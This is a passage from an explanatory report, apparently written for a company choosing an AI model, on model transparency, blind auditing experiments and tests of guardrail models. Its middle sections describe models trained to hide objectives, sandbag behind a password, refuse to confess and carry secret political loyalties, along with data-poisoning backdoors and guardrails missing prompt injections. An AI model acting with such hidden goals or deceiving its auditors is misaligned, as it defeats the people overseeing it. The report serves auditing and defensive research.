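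| Points earned for disclosing | DeepSeek | Meta | Alibaba | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model (of 4) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Properties of the training data (of 5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risks (of 5) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Safeguards (of 5) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Monitoring after release (of 7) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The open developers earned 12 of 27 possible points for disclosing how they built their models, and the closed developers earned one. For disclosing risks, safeguards and monitoring, the open developers earned 5 of 51 points and the closed developers earned 29. A company that chose an open model out of concern for safety would therefore get very little safety information from its developer.

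Some of the differences between what open and closed developers disclose have innocent explanations. Anyone who downloads an open model can see its size and structure, so its developer reveals nothing extra by describing them. A closed developer runs its model as a service, so it can report on how it monitors use, while an open developer can't monitor what people do with their copies. But an open developer can still test a model's risks before release and publish the results.

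The Stanford team has not published a newer edition. In October 2026, *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied 24 of the team's indicators, all concerning the main stage of training before any fine-tuning, to 41 downloadable models. The 27 open-weight releases met an average of 5.2 indicators. The other 14, whose developers had also released training code and either the data or detailed information about it, met an average of 16.1. No open-weight release met more than ten, and every release in the more open group met at least 14. Part of the gap comes from the grouping, because the researchers sorted models by whether code and data were available, and some of the indicators give credit for the same thing.

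Disclosure also tends to shrink from one version to the next. When Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases, the score had fallen in 11 and risen in six. DeepSeek's early models met six indicators, while its V4-Flash met three. The first Llama report named its data sources and gave the share of each, but later Llama reports do not. The method may overstate the losses, because a developer lost credit if it reused its old data without saying so. But a buyer can't assume that an earlier report still describes the new model either.

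Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires (*The State of Open Source AI*, 2026). Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the shortfall. The requirement can be met, since the same report describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code.

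### Model cards and risk management

Most developers describe a model in a model card, a short document on its download page. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Of these, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had some safety information, but only 21.2% had a policy on acceptable use.

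Even the 75.2% figure overstates how much developers disclose about safety, because Chae and colleagues searched the cards for safety-related words, and many safety sections contain only a general warning that the model may produce harmful content. The broadband company can't learn from such a warning how the developer tested the model or what made it fail. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a smaller study of 100 cards, similarly found that developers often mentioned safety evaluation, bias and limitations but rarely in any depth, although they usually described a model's structure and test scores in detail.

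Chae and colleagues found that the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much information model cards contained about safety and governance. The developer mattered much more, with Meta and Google generally writing more about safety than Alibaba's Qwen team. This bears on the hope that having many users will make open models safer, because if users were pressing developers for safety information, one would expect the most popular models to have better cards.

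In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) studied the ten organisations whose 2025 language models had the most downloads. They read the documents for each organisation's most popular model, looking for five safety measures that matter particularly when anyone can download and alter a model.

| Safety measure | What the developer does | Models whose documents mention it (of 10) |
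|---|---|---|
| Safe data curation | Keeps harmful material out of the training data | 6 |
| Tamper-resistant training | Trains the model so that safeguards are harder to remove | 0 |
| Tampering tests | Alters the model as an attacker would and checks what it then does | 1 |
| Staged release | Gives limited access before publishing the weights | 0 |
| Provenance methods | Makes copies and altered versions easier to trace | 0 |

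Only OpenAI's gpt-oss had tampering tests, and it had a whole paper on them. The documents for four of the ten models mentioned none of the five measures. One of these models was GLM-4.5, whose developer, Z.AI, later helped write a risk management framework for open-weight models.

Casper and colleagues stress that their table is not a scorecard and that a developer may have taken a measure without reporting it. They also left out separate guardrail models, which several of these developers have released. Some of the measures barely work yet. They report that the best tamper-resistant training withstands only a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, so its absence from the documents may reflect a lack of good methods more than carelessness. Developers can, however, run tampering tests before release and publish the results, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

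### "Open" as a marketing label

Critics accuse some developers of calling a model "open" to benefit from the reputation of open-source software, a practice often called openwashing. According to the European Open Source AI Index, the label is valuable because users associate open source with a degree of transparency and security that much proprietary software doesn't match. At a conference session described in the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025), Gabriel Toscano of Duke University discussed the many models presented as open and how inconsistently people understand the term.

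Licences can add to the confusion, because a buyer who sees a familiar software licence might reasonably expect more than the weights. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have a licence that the Initiative has approved, but that this doesn't mean they meet its definition of open-source AI.

The audits show that most releases labelled "open" are less open than the label implies, but not that developers meant to mislead anyone. Some presumably use "open" to mean "free to download", as many of their users do.

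Defenders of partial release reply that weights are useful even when the documents are poor. For example, DeepSeek-R1's documents mention none of the five safety measures, but Casper and colleagues say its release let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the most capable ones. The company Writer scored 40 points higher than DeepSeek on the index, but its customers can't look inside its flagship model or test an altered copy.

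This reply is partly convincing. If the broadband company wants to know whether forged staff notes fool a model, it would learn more from testing the weights for a week than from reading a hundred pages by the developer. The weights are much less useful for answering questions about the training data. They also don't help a company that has nobody to run the tests, and that kind of company is the most likely to rely on the label.

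### What a buyer can learn from the scores

The most useful part of the index for a buyer is probably the reports behind the scores, because the total weights every indicator equally. A company gets as many points for disclosing its water use as for publishing the results of its risk tests. The total can also stay the same when disclosures change. Islam and Zaman scored both OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, models from the Allen Institute for AI, at 17, although OLMo 3 had gained three indicators and lost three others.

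Transparency rankings depend heavily on which questions are asked. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, includes a transparency score based on the EU AI Act's documentation requirements. Google's Gemma 3 scored 31 out of 42, placing it joint third among 39 models. Islam and Zaman gave Gemma 3 four out of 24 because they asked only about its training. The German score may be more useful to a public body with legal paperwork to complete, and Islam and Zaman's to a company worried about what is in the training data.

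Disclosure scores also don't measure safety, since a developer can describe a risky model thoroughly or say little about a safe one. Anthropic had less than half of IBM's score on the Stanford index. But *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic came first among nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, for which independent experts grade companies on safety.

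A buyer can use some gaps in the reports to decide what to test for itself. No company in the index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions it used to test its model. A model may therefore have done well on a published test partly because the answers were in its training data. The broadband company can avoid this problem by testing models on old complaints it has received, which have never been public.

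Buyers should also check how a developer handles updates, since a change to the model could invalidate earlier test results. All 13 companies in the index publish a change log, but six, including Amazon, Meta and DeepSeek, don't disclose how they number and retire versions. *Silent Updates* (2026) rates nine providers on how well they disclose changes after launch. They earned 44% of the available points on average, with OpenAI the highest at 62% and Meta the lowest. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines avoids this problem, because its copy changes only when the company chooses to change it. A company that rents an open model from a hosting firm loses some of that protection. Most of the seven hosts in the same study did not fully disclose when they compressed a model to save memory or switched to a newer version.

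The index also suggests that companies disclose more when asked. Their scores rose by almost ten points on average after the researchers showed them drafts, and some of that gain came from new or clearer disclosures. A buyer with a contract to offer may have more leverage than a group of academics. The broadband company could send each vendor a questionnaire on the 20 or so indicators that matter for a refund agent and accept confidential answers where a vendor won't publish, though it would still have no independent evidence for most of the answers.

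## Auditing experiments: what more access lets inspectors find

An independent auditor could supply that evidence if the vendor gave them enough access to the system. Casper and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit, but outside auditors of the leading closed models mostly got only that.

An auditor who can only send inputs can prove that a fault exists by triggering it, but no number of harmless answers proves that the model has no faults. The auditor also has to guess which inputs to try, so the results depend on which faults the auditor thought of. A developer that knows the test cases can train the model to pass them without fixing the problem.

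Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who wants to know whether a model shifts its answers to suit the user's politics. An auditor with black-box access can compare the answers given to self-described conservatives and liberals, but may miss the questions on which the answers differ. White-box access also lets the auditor train a small classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics internally and so can't adapt its answers to them. This would be stronger evidence than any list of even-handed answers, though Casper and colleagues admit that such tools are still imperfect.

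In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) are more favourable to black-box audits. They call black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit and think that full access to everything behind a model is often unnecessary. One of their reasons is that black-box evidence is easy to attribute. If the broadband company's agent pays out £400 in a test, the agent is plainly at fault, whereas a suspicious example in the training data might never have affected any answer. The same test also works on any model, whatever is inside it. But they agree that black-box audits can't establish what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice.

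The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Black-box tests are good at proving failures that somebody has thought of, and Casper and colleagues worry mostly about failures that nobody has. But they surveyed existing techniques and didn't measure how much more auditors find with each kind of access. To measure that, researchers need a model with a known flaw, so they plant one, keep it secret from the auditors and see who finds it.

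### Two blind auditing games

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit mistakes in reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, and then trained it not to reveal this. For example, its training text included the claim that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong.

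Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They examined the model's internal activity, tried to provoke it in conversation and searched the data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

This supports the view that access matters, but the successful teams had both weights and data, so it doesn't show which helped more. The single failure could also be bad luck. And because the game didn't test inspectors on models with nothing wrong, it couldn't measure how often they raise false alarms.

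The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then ran a harder test with two partners. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) examined whether inspectors can detect sandbagging, which is when a model hides its abilities during testing. One team prepared five models. Some did badly on certain tests unless a password appeared in the question. The others did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might mislead an inspector.

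A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, but it couldn't train the models. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three normal models as sandbaggers. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, which is still below the average of 2.5 expected from guessing at random.

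More access produced better evidence. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance, which exposed a sandbagger the team had missed. But the same training sometimes improved innocent models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The probes correctly identified one sandbagger on many tests, but double negatives also triggered them. Black-box methods had mostly worked in a practice round with simpler models, so the inspectors' poor result was due in large part to opponents who were trying to fool them.

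### AuditBench

Games with human teams are slow, and nobody can play again after learning the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human inspectors with an AI agent and tested it on 56 models. They built and ran the test as follows:

1. They chose 14 behaviours. Some of these show up in ordinary conversation, such as constant flattery. Others appear only in particular situations. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.
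2. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to have each behaviour. Half the copies learned from example conversations that showed the behaviour, and half from invented documents that described it.
3. They trained each copy not to confess when questioned, using either a weaker or a stronger method. With 14 behaviours, two ways to plant each one and two ways to hide it, this gave 56 models.
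4. An investigator agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right.
5. They repeated this 16 times per model with each of 13 sets of tools, which comes to 896 runs per set.

Every set included plain chat, and the most successful sets added an unusual way of getting text out of the model. With prefilling, the investigator writes the first few words of the model's answer and the model continues it. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of a reply. With text completion, the model continues raw text without the usual chat formatting. All three are black-box techniques, because the investigator sees only text. They may work because the model learned to keep its secret when answering as an assistant, and these techniques have it do something else.

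| What the investigator had besides plain chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated black-box auditing tool | 30.9% |
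| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The investigator did much better with the helper model, which wrote a wide range of prompts for the technique, ran them all and returned the results. Without the helper, the investigator often didn't use the tools it had. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs where that tool was available.

Results for the five white-box tools depended on how the model had acquired and hidden its behaviour. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the investigator's success rate by three to four percentage points compared with plain chat.

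One model criticised AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. With plain chat, the investigator found this in one of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can label, raised that to eight by revealing features about AI governance, which the investigator followed up. Activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, raised it to 14. But the investigator found the behaviour in 15 runs with text completion, and in 15 using prefilling with a helper, without looking inside the model.

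None of the white-box tools helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. User sampling, which has the model write the user's messages, helped in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another. The model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then checked how it treated people from other companies.

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool finds and how the investigator uses it. On a model that cheated at programming tests, the sparse autoencoders pointed to the formats used in programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them. The white-box scores therefore depend on the investigator's skill as well as the tools. The investigator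 ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model from October 2025, and a stronger one might learn more from the same internals.

### Sampling that closed services restrict

AuditBench's results are awkward for supporters of open weights. Weights add to an audit mainly by letting the auditor look inside the model, and the three best tools didn't do that. An auditor who could sample freely from a closed model could apparently do as well as one who had downloaded it.

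But many closed services don't allow free sampling. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended prefilling to customers as a "powerful technique". *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a notice from the agent software company Agno, reports that Claude 4.6 and later models no longer support it. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October, a request can return an error if it uses prefilling or changes the settings for how randomly the model picks its words.

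User sampling and text completion need even more control. A chat service normally wraps each message in markers that separate the user's words from the model's, and the customer can't remove them. A company that runs its own copy of the model decides exactly what text goes in, so it can use all three techniques. An auditor using a service that enforces the chat format has roughly the same access as the AuditBench investigator with plain chat, which failed in almost two thirds of its runs.

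Open weights therefore do help auditors, but the benefit in AuditBench came from being able to run the model in unusual ways, which is a less obvious reason than the one supporters of open weights usually give. A vendor could give vetted auditors that access without publishing anything. It may have good reason to withhold that access from everyone else, since attackers use prefilling to get past a model's safeguards.

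Casper and colleagues describe two ways to give auditors still more access without leaking the weights. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock version of the model and have the vendor run them on the real one, or they could work on the vendor's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Both require the vendor's agreement, whereas the broadband company can test a model it has downloaded without anyone's permission.

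Better sampling may not be enough to find a well-hidden flaw. The helper tools helped most with models that had learned from documents, where text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs. With models that had learned from conversations and been given the stronger training against confession, no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points, and the average success rate across tools was 22.2%.

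### The secret-loyalty study

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a flaw that almost never appears in ordinary conversation, whereas many of the AuditBench behaviours eventually do. A model has a secret loyalty if somebody has trained it to advance a particular person's or organisation's interests without telling its users. They trained versions of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model, in three sizes from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each version encouraged users to take extreme action that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already seemed to hold extreme views of a certain kind.

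The loyalty was reliable and very narrow. It appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition and in at most 2.5% of similar ones that didn't. When the test conversations named a different politician, it appeared at most once in 100.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five black-box techniques, each with ten prompts written in advance. They asked each model directly about its loyalties, prefilled its answer, prefilled a private scratchpad in which it planned the answer, had it continue raw text, and let it write both sides of a conversation. They also varied how much the auditor knew at the start.

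| What the auditor knew | Answers that exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The same, plus the situation that triggers this one | 0% |
| The same as in the second row, plus the politician it favours | 0–17%, depending on the model and technique |

The zeros cover seven trained models and 3,150 answers. Petri, which holds whole conversations and adapts to the replies, couldn't reliably distinguish the trained models from untrained ones at these levels of knowledge either. When the auditor knew both the politician and the trigger, Petri brought out the loyalty in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. But the smallest untrained model also gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time, so even then an auditor needs an untrained model for comparison.

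These techniques overlap with the best ones in AuditBench, but Lamerton and Roger used them without a helper model and tried only ten fixed prompts, so a more persistent auditor might do better. Even so, the auditor did much better once it knew the politician's name, which suggests that the broadband company should test for specific suspicions, such as whether a model steers customers towards its developer's own products. A general search for anything odd would probably miss such behaviour.

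Looking at the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the planted conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions, drew 100 at random from each mixture, and had another language model rate how worrying each one was on a scale from one to five.

| Planted share of the data | Conversations with the top rating | Of these, planted |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
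| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The samples were tiny, but the screening found planted examples in all three mixtures without anyone telling the model which politician to look for. Anyone who read the flagged conversations would have seen the politician's name and could then have tested the model for loyalty to that politician. But the screening also flags innocent conversations, and at a rate of two in every 100, it would wrongly flag about 20,000 in a set of a million.

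Lamerton and Roger didn't try any white-box methods. They think these might succeed where questioning failed, since other researchers have detected simpler backdoors with probes. The study therefore shows that data can reveal more than conversation with the model, but not that data can reveal more than weights.

### Poisoned training data

Outsiders, as well as dishonest developers, can tamper with a model. They can put poisoned documents on the public web, where developers collect huge amounts of training text. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for a large model.

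Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a backdoor's success depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

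Gibberish is a mild harm, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar backdoor. But they found the same pattern when they poisoned the assistant training instead. This backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

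For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, or about one part in 600,000. If all the documents were of similar length, someone who read 100 of them at random would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of finding a poisoned one. An inspector would have to screen all the text with a filter that raises very few false alarms. Lamerton and Roger's samples were far easier to search because at least 3% of the conversations were planted.

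An attacker who wants a subtler flaw probably has to leave more evidence. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, a simple backdoor with a fixed phrase worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples, while the secret loyalty needed a training set of about 60,000. But some attacks leave almost no visible evidence. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poisoned a dataset, and the attack survived all 11 defences they tried on the data. Audits of the trained model caught some simple versions of the attack but did poorly when the behaviour depended on a trigger.

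Published data may still be more useful to an inspector than published weights. Someone with only the weights must either guess what triggers a hidden behaviour or recognise it in the model's internal activity, and these attempts have often failed in experiments so far. A planted example in the data often describes the behaviour explicitly. Inspecting data has also revealed problems that nobody planted. Casper and colleagues cite two audits of widely used public training datasets that found hateful material and images of child abuse that earlier users had overlooked.

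This conclusion is tentative because nobody has compared a team given only the weights with a team given only the data. It also assumes that the developer publishes the data it actually used. Even inspectors with both the weights and the data can't guarantee that a model has no backdoors, because some are provably undetectable. The broadband company can rarely choose to inspect the data, since most open-weight developers keep it private. A closed vendor that showed its training data to an independent auditor might therefore offer better protection against planted flaws than an open-weight developer that kept its data private.

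### How far planted flaws resemble natural ones

Researchers planted the flaws in all of these experiments, and natural flaws could be easier or harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues think their planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, because training a finished model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of it in ways that tools can read. Taylor and colleagues point out that natural sandbagging might be easier to catch, because a model that sandbagged of its own accord might reason about it in writing, where a monitor could see it. Their models had learned to underperform directly, without needing to reason about it.

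Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden rules for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. The quality of the models' ordinary conversation had dropped to 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. Wang and colleagues then retrained the models with a less damaging method and tested them with the logit lens, a white-box tool that shows which words a model favours partway through its calculations. The tool tended to recover the hidden rule better in the models whose general abilities had improved most.

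In a second group of 19 models, the logit lens again worked better the closer a model's abilities were to the original's. Tests on damaged models may therefore make white-box tools look worse than they are. But Wang and colleagues also found that training on invented documents leaves traces in a model's internal activity that reveal the planted behaviour, which would make the same tools look better. Half of the AuditBench models learned from such documents, and white-box tools did best on those models.

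Few natural cases are available for comparison. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes one from July 2025, when people noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's views before answering some political questions. xAI said this was unintended and attributed it to the model's information about its own origins. Grok 4's weights weren't public, so people found the behaviour with only black-box access, but nobody had trained the model to hide it.

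The broadband company's agent's weakness to forged staff notes is closer to the Grok case than to a secret loyalty. Nobody has trained the model to conceal this weakness, so testing it with a few dozen forged notes would probably expose the problem, with or without access to the weights. The training data might not help inspectors trace the cause, because the model could have learned to obey official-looking text from millions of ordinary documents, none of which would look suspicious.

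## Tests of published guardrail models

The broadband company can't expect an audit to find every weakness in its main model, so it relies heavily on the guardrails around that model. Many guardrails are also models that anyone can download, so outsiders have measured how many harmful requests they catch and how many harmless ones they block by mistake.

### Ten models on old and new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten downloadable guardrail models on 1,445 English prompts, 935 harmful and 510 harmless. Public collections supplied 1,300 of the prompts, and Young created the other 145 for the study. The table gives the accuracy, or share of prompts classified correctly, of five of the models.

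| Model | All prompts | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 85.3% | 82.0% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B (Allen Institute for AI) | 82.8% | 78.0% | 91.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | 81.0% | 77.1% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B (IBM) | 55.5% | 49.9% | 65.7% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
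| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 48.4% | 21.8% | 97.3% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Qwen3Guard had the best overall score, 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The older Granite model's accuracy fell least, by 6.5 points, but it was little better than chance on either set.

Part of the fall in accuracy comes from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the two sets. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, and most guardrails let harmless prompts through, whereas 135 of the 145 new prompts were harmful. Young's figures imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only about a third of the harmful new ones, so it did perform worse on the new prompts. Llama Guard 3 caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its apparent 26-point fall mostly reflects how poorly it detected harmful prompts of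 any kind.

Because there are only 145 new prompts, the scores on them could be off by about eight points either way, far too little to explain Qwen3Guard's result. The labels are a bigger worry, because the prompts that a guardrail was supposed to stop apparently include a customer's request for a late refund after a death in the family and a question about which household chemicals people should never mix. A general safety classifier is arguably right to allow both, and the broadband company would probably want the refund request to reach its agent or a member of staff.

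Results also depend on the tester's set-up. When Young changed the wording of the instructions accompanying each prompt, ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's changed by only one point. Two models sometimes replied to the request instead of classifying it (13.6% and 11.1% of cases). A company's software should therefore treat anything other than a clear verdict as a failed check.

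### Contamination of test sets

A test set is contaminated if its questions are in the training data of the model being tested. The model can then do well from memory. Young suspects that this happened with some of the guardrails but can't prove it. Qwen3Guard might instead have learned the general style of public test prompts, or the new prompts might have been harder.

The surest way to tell whether a guardrail was trained on test questions is to search its training data for them. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, did this for a Polish guardrail they had built. It had an F1 score of 99.7 on PL-Guard, a respected public test. (F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a guardrail catches most harmful items and is usually right when it flags one.) They then found 899 of the test's 900 items in their training data, because they had included the whole test as one of many sources,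 and they discarded the result. On four other public tests, with any overlapping items removed, the model scored between 56 and 67.

Górski and colleagues could not run the same check on Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard or a third downloadable guardrail because they didn't have the training data. Outsiders can use published weights to notice a suspicious drop in performance on new prompts, but they usually need the training data to confirm the cause.

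A fall in scores can also mislead. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that one widely used detector scored a perfect F1 on a test that overlapped with public data and zero on 200 unseen examples, and attributes the drop to memorisation. But the detector's makers built it to spot prompt injection, and the second test was about harmful requests, so the score may have dropped simply because the detector wasn't designed for that task.

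Even to suspect that a model's score came from memory, outsiders need the test prompts, so that they can look for them in training data or write new ones to compare. They also need a model that they can run as often as they like and that stays the same between tests. If a vendor reports only its score on a private test and forbids outsiders to run their own tests, nobody else can discover that the score came from memory. Young left out commercial services because their terms restrict this kind of testing. But *Poly-Guard* (2025) included services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon among 19 guardrails, so closed services can sometimes be tested.

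Publishing test prompts also eventually spoils them, because they tend to end up in training data. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's report on its own detector, acknowledges that well-known prompt-injection tests are almost certainly in the training data of every modern base model, including the one its product uses. Young withheld the detailed templates for the new prompts, which keeps them out of training data and away from attackers but prevents anyone else from rerunning the test that produced the 33.8%. An independent body could hold a secret test, run it on each new guardrail and publish the prompts when it retires them.

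### Newer tests

Results from 2026 support Young's main conclusion that public test scores overstate how well guardrails work. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, removed benchmark items whose labels conflicted with their own safety policy and found that many models now score above 95 on several public benchmarks. They then compared guardrails on 3,195 requests of their own, including many borderline ones, and set each model to flag at most 5% of the harmless requests. Their own guardrail caught 78.6% of the harmful requests. The other dedicated guardrails caught between 40% and 66%, with Qwen3Guard at about 45%.

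Ovalle and colleagues work for Reflection, which made both the test and the winning model, so the size of the model's lead deserves some scepticism. But Reflection has released the weights, so a competitor can try the model on a test less likely to favour it.

False-alarm rates differ even more than detection rates. At their default settings, the other dedicated guardrails in Reflection's test flagged between 4.8% and 29.3% of harmless requests. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports a rate of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4 on another set of harmless prompts. *Exstill* (2026), whose developer has its own guardrails to promote, reports rates of 17.8% to 29.2% for three rival models on harmless prompts that sound harmful. *TRACE* (2026) found that some of 18 guardrails blocked a lot of safe content while others missed a lot of harmful content. A guardrail's false-alarm rate depends on what people send it.

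### Other languages

Guardrail models that perform well in English don't always perform well in other languages. *Exstill* reports that Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 75.8 on English prompts and 56.3 on prompts in five other languages, while the score of a small version of Qwen3Guard fell by less than two points.

The losses are larger in languages with less training text. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, started from questions by 155 experts in six African countries, including doctors, teachers and lawyers. They used language models to turn these into safety policies and conversations, and software to translate both into ten African languages. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a written policy, changed as follows:

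| Version | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion parameters | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| 120 billion parameters | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |

Only one of the eight guardrails did as well in the African languages as in English, and it scored only 58.3 in English. Bad translation may explain some of the other seven's drop in the African languages, although Abdullahi and colleagues discarded the translations with the lowest quality scores. A company that uses gpt-oss-safeguard should apparently keep its policy in English even if its customers write in another language.

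*From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) reports that in Mozilla.ai's work on advice for refugees, guardrails gave different scores under identical policies in English and Farsi. Mozilla.ai could discover this because it could write the policies and choose the guardrails itself. Pakzad points out that guardrails used to be mostly proprietary classifiers, which the public saw only through unexplained refusals.

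### Agents

Most guardrail models were trained on conversations, and they often do badly on records of agents using tools. *AgentDoG* (2026) tested guardrails on 500 agent runs, half of them unsafe. Llama Guard 4 caught 16.4% of the unsafe runs and Qwen3Guard caught 10.8%. PolyGuard caught 87.6%, but judging by its results, it also flagged about 40% of the safe runs. Three new guardrails trained on agent runs caught at least 95.6%, but their developers had generated the test in much the same way as the training data, though with different tools. On another team's test, the three caught 77% to 87%. Training on agent runs therefore seems to help a lot, though somewhat less than it appears from the first test.

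*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 general-purpose models with seven specialised guardrails on more than 1,000 agent runs, and the general-purpose models did consistently better. A model's resistance to standard jailbreaks (attempts to make it break its rules) was almost unrelated to how well it judged agents. Its ability to read structured data, such as tool commands, mattered much more. The broadband company therefore can't use a guardrail's score on chat prompts to predict how it will handle a refund command.

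Attacks like the forged staff note are the company's main concern. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, also from Mozilla.ai, tests ten detectors on instructions hidden in emails and tables. The detectors caught between 2% and 100% of the attacks in emails. One caught 82% of the attacks in emails but 2% of those in tables. Mozilla.ai recommends PIGuard, which caught 96% of the attacks in emails and 94% of those in tables, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about a quarter of harmless prompts.

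Catching an unsafe action doesn't necessarily mean the agent will complete the task safely. In *OSGuard* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer, the best guardrail judged 79.9% of single actions correctly. Without a guardrail, the agent finished 37.8% of its tasks unsafely. Adding the best one reduced that figure only modestly and did not increase the share of tasks completed safely. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) reported a better result for a guardrail that steps in while the agent is working. Its false-alarm rate was only 0.5%, but it corrected only 19.9% of the agents' failures.

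### A million requests

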